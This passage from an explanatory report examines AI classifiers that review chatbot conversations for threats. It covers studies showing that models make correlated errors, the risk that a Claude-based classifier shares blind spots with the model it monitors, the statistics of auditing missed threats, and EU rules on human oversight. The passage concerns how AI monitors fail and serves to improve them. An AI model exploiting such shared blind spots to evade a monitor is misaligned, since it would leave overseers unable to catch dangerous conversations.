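Other studies also found that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using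 a different type of AI may not prevent shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, although disagreement among the human raters may explain some of this.

None of these experiments tested a chatbot and its reviewer on real threats. Whether the two share blind spots is especially relevant to Anthropic, whose classifiers are versions of Claude, the model they monitor. A classifier has a different task and extra training, so its blind spots may differ from the chatbot's. Anthropic could measure the overlap by giving both models the same set of known dangerous conversations.

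People don't automatically provide an independent check either. In the Claude Code experiment, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers rejected only six of them. If the testers had been as likely to reject these commands as any others, they would have rejected about 16. Some commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

### Three million conversations

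Suppose that a company has replaced its reviewers and wants to know what the software misses. It takes a random sample of *n* conversations and has people label them. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that the sample contains no errors is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If the company finds no errors, it can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below

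3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that some claims about software take little work to check and others take an enormous amount. The table assumes that the sample contains no errors and that each conversation takes ten minutes to read.

| Claim to confirm | Conversations to label | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 bans are wrong | 300 | 50 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 dismissed flags are real threats | 3,000 | 500 hours |
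| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 unflagged conversations contain a threat | 3,000,000 | 500,000 hours |

Checking an AI reviewer's decisions on flags is practical. In the example with 900 million users, the AI would dismiss about 90,000 flags a week. Reading everything without the AI would take 505 people, but 17 could label 3,000 of the dismissed flags in a week. If they found no threats, the company could be fairly sure that the AI had wrongly dismissed no more than about 90 of the 810 real threats.

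Checking the conversations that the software never flagged is much harder. Reading three million of them would take about 320 people a year, or 32 people at one minute per conversation. The company would also have to find no threats in them, and the chance of that would be only 22% even if the true rate were one in two million, which is comfortably better than the target. If the labellers missed 30% of the threats, the company would need about 4.3 million conversations to support the same claim. The labellers might well miss more than 30%, because threats would be so rare in this sample.

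Having another AI label the sample would be far cheaper, but it could find no threats simply because it had the same blind spots as the AI being checked. The company would first have to measure how often the labelling model misses threats that people can recognise. A new product model or a change in slang could also make the result out of date, and the company would then have to redo at least some of the work.

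### Cheaper ways to find what was missed

The company can save a lot of reading by sampling where missed threats are most likely to be. Suppose it has good evidence that at least half of them are among the 3.2% of unflagged conversations with the highest scores, as half of the hateful tweets were among the top 3.2%. To support the one-in-a-million claim, it would then need a clean sample of only about 192,000 conversations from that group, instead of three million from all unflagged conversations.

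That assumption is risky because the software has already flagged the conversations it scored highest, and the threats it missed are ones it scored too low. Using a different model to rank the unflagged conversations would help, but only where its errors differ from the first model's. Targeted sampling is therefore much better at finding missed threats than at proving there are few of them, so the company should still read some conversations at random.

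Another method is to seed the system with conversations that people already know are dangerous and count how many the software flags. This avoids the problem of rarity. If the software flags all 300 seeded cases, its miss rate for cases of that kind is probably below 1%. If it misses 30, the miss rate is about 10%, plus or minus 3 or 4 percentage points. But the result applies only to the kinds of threat that somebody thought to include. People should write or choose many of the seeds, because an AI might leave out the same cases that another AI would miss.

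Reports from outside take the company little effort to collect and can reveal threats nobody thought to test for. Suppose relatives and police report 20 dangerous users to a company, which finds that its software had already flagged 18 of them. That suggests a recall of about 90%, although with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The users relatives notice may also be the easiest for software to detect. Private chats produce few such reports, so the company should follow up every one. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the police had released her name.

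Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. In part of their work, 100 human-labelled examples were enough to choose a suitable voting method. That many examples can reveal a blind spot that affects one case in ten, but not one that affects one case in 10,000.

### What the law reserves for people

EU law requires human involvement in some appeals. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires online platforms to have qualified staff supervise their decisions on complaints, and doesn't let them leave those decisions entirely to software. The original decision can be fully automated, as 94.1% of TikTok's removals in the EU are. The wording seems to let AI do most of the work on an appeal if staff supervise it.

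The rule covers only platforms, and the EU classes ChatGPT as a search engine, so someone banned over a private chat may have no right to a human decision under this article.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is broader in one respect. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to, but in those cases the person can usually ask for a human to intervene. Sending the police to someone's home without human review would probably count as a significant effect. Losing a chatbot account is a less clear case, though it could be serious for someone who depends on the account for work. The rules may change. In July, the law firm Addleshaw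 Goddard (2026) reported that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still going through the EU's legislative process.

The EU AI Act has the most detailed duty of human oversight, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. For some biometric identification systems, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

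None of these oversight duties applies yet. According to the amended dates on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as AI used as a safety component.

Ordinary chatbots will mostly fall outside the duty even then. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. General conversation isn't among the eight areas of high-risk use that Addleshaw Goddard lists: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A chatbot sold for screening job applicants could qualify as high-risk, and keeping a person involved wouldn't change that. According to the law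 firm Freshfields's account of the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't escape the rules just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Its instructions and advertising must also be consistent with the exclusion.
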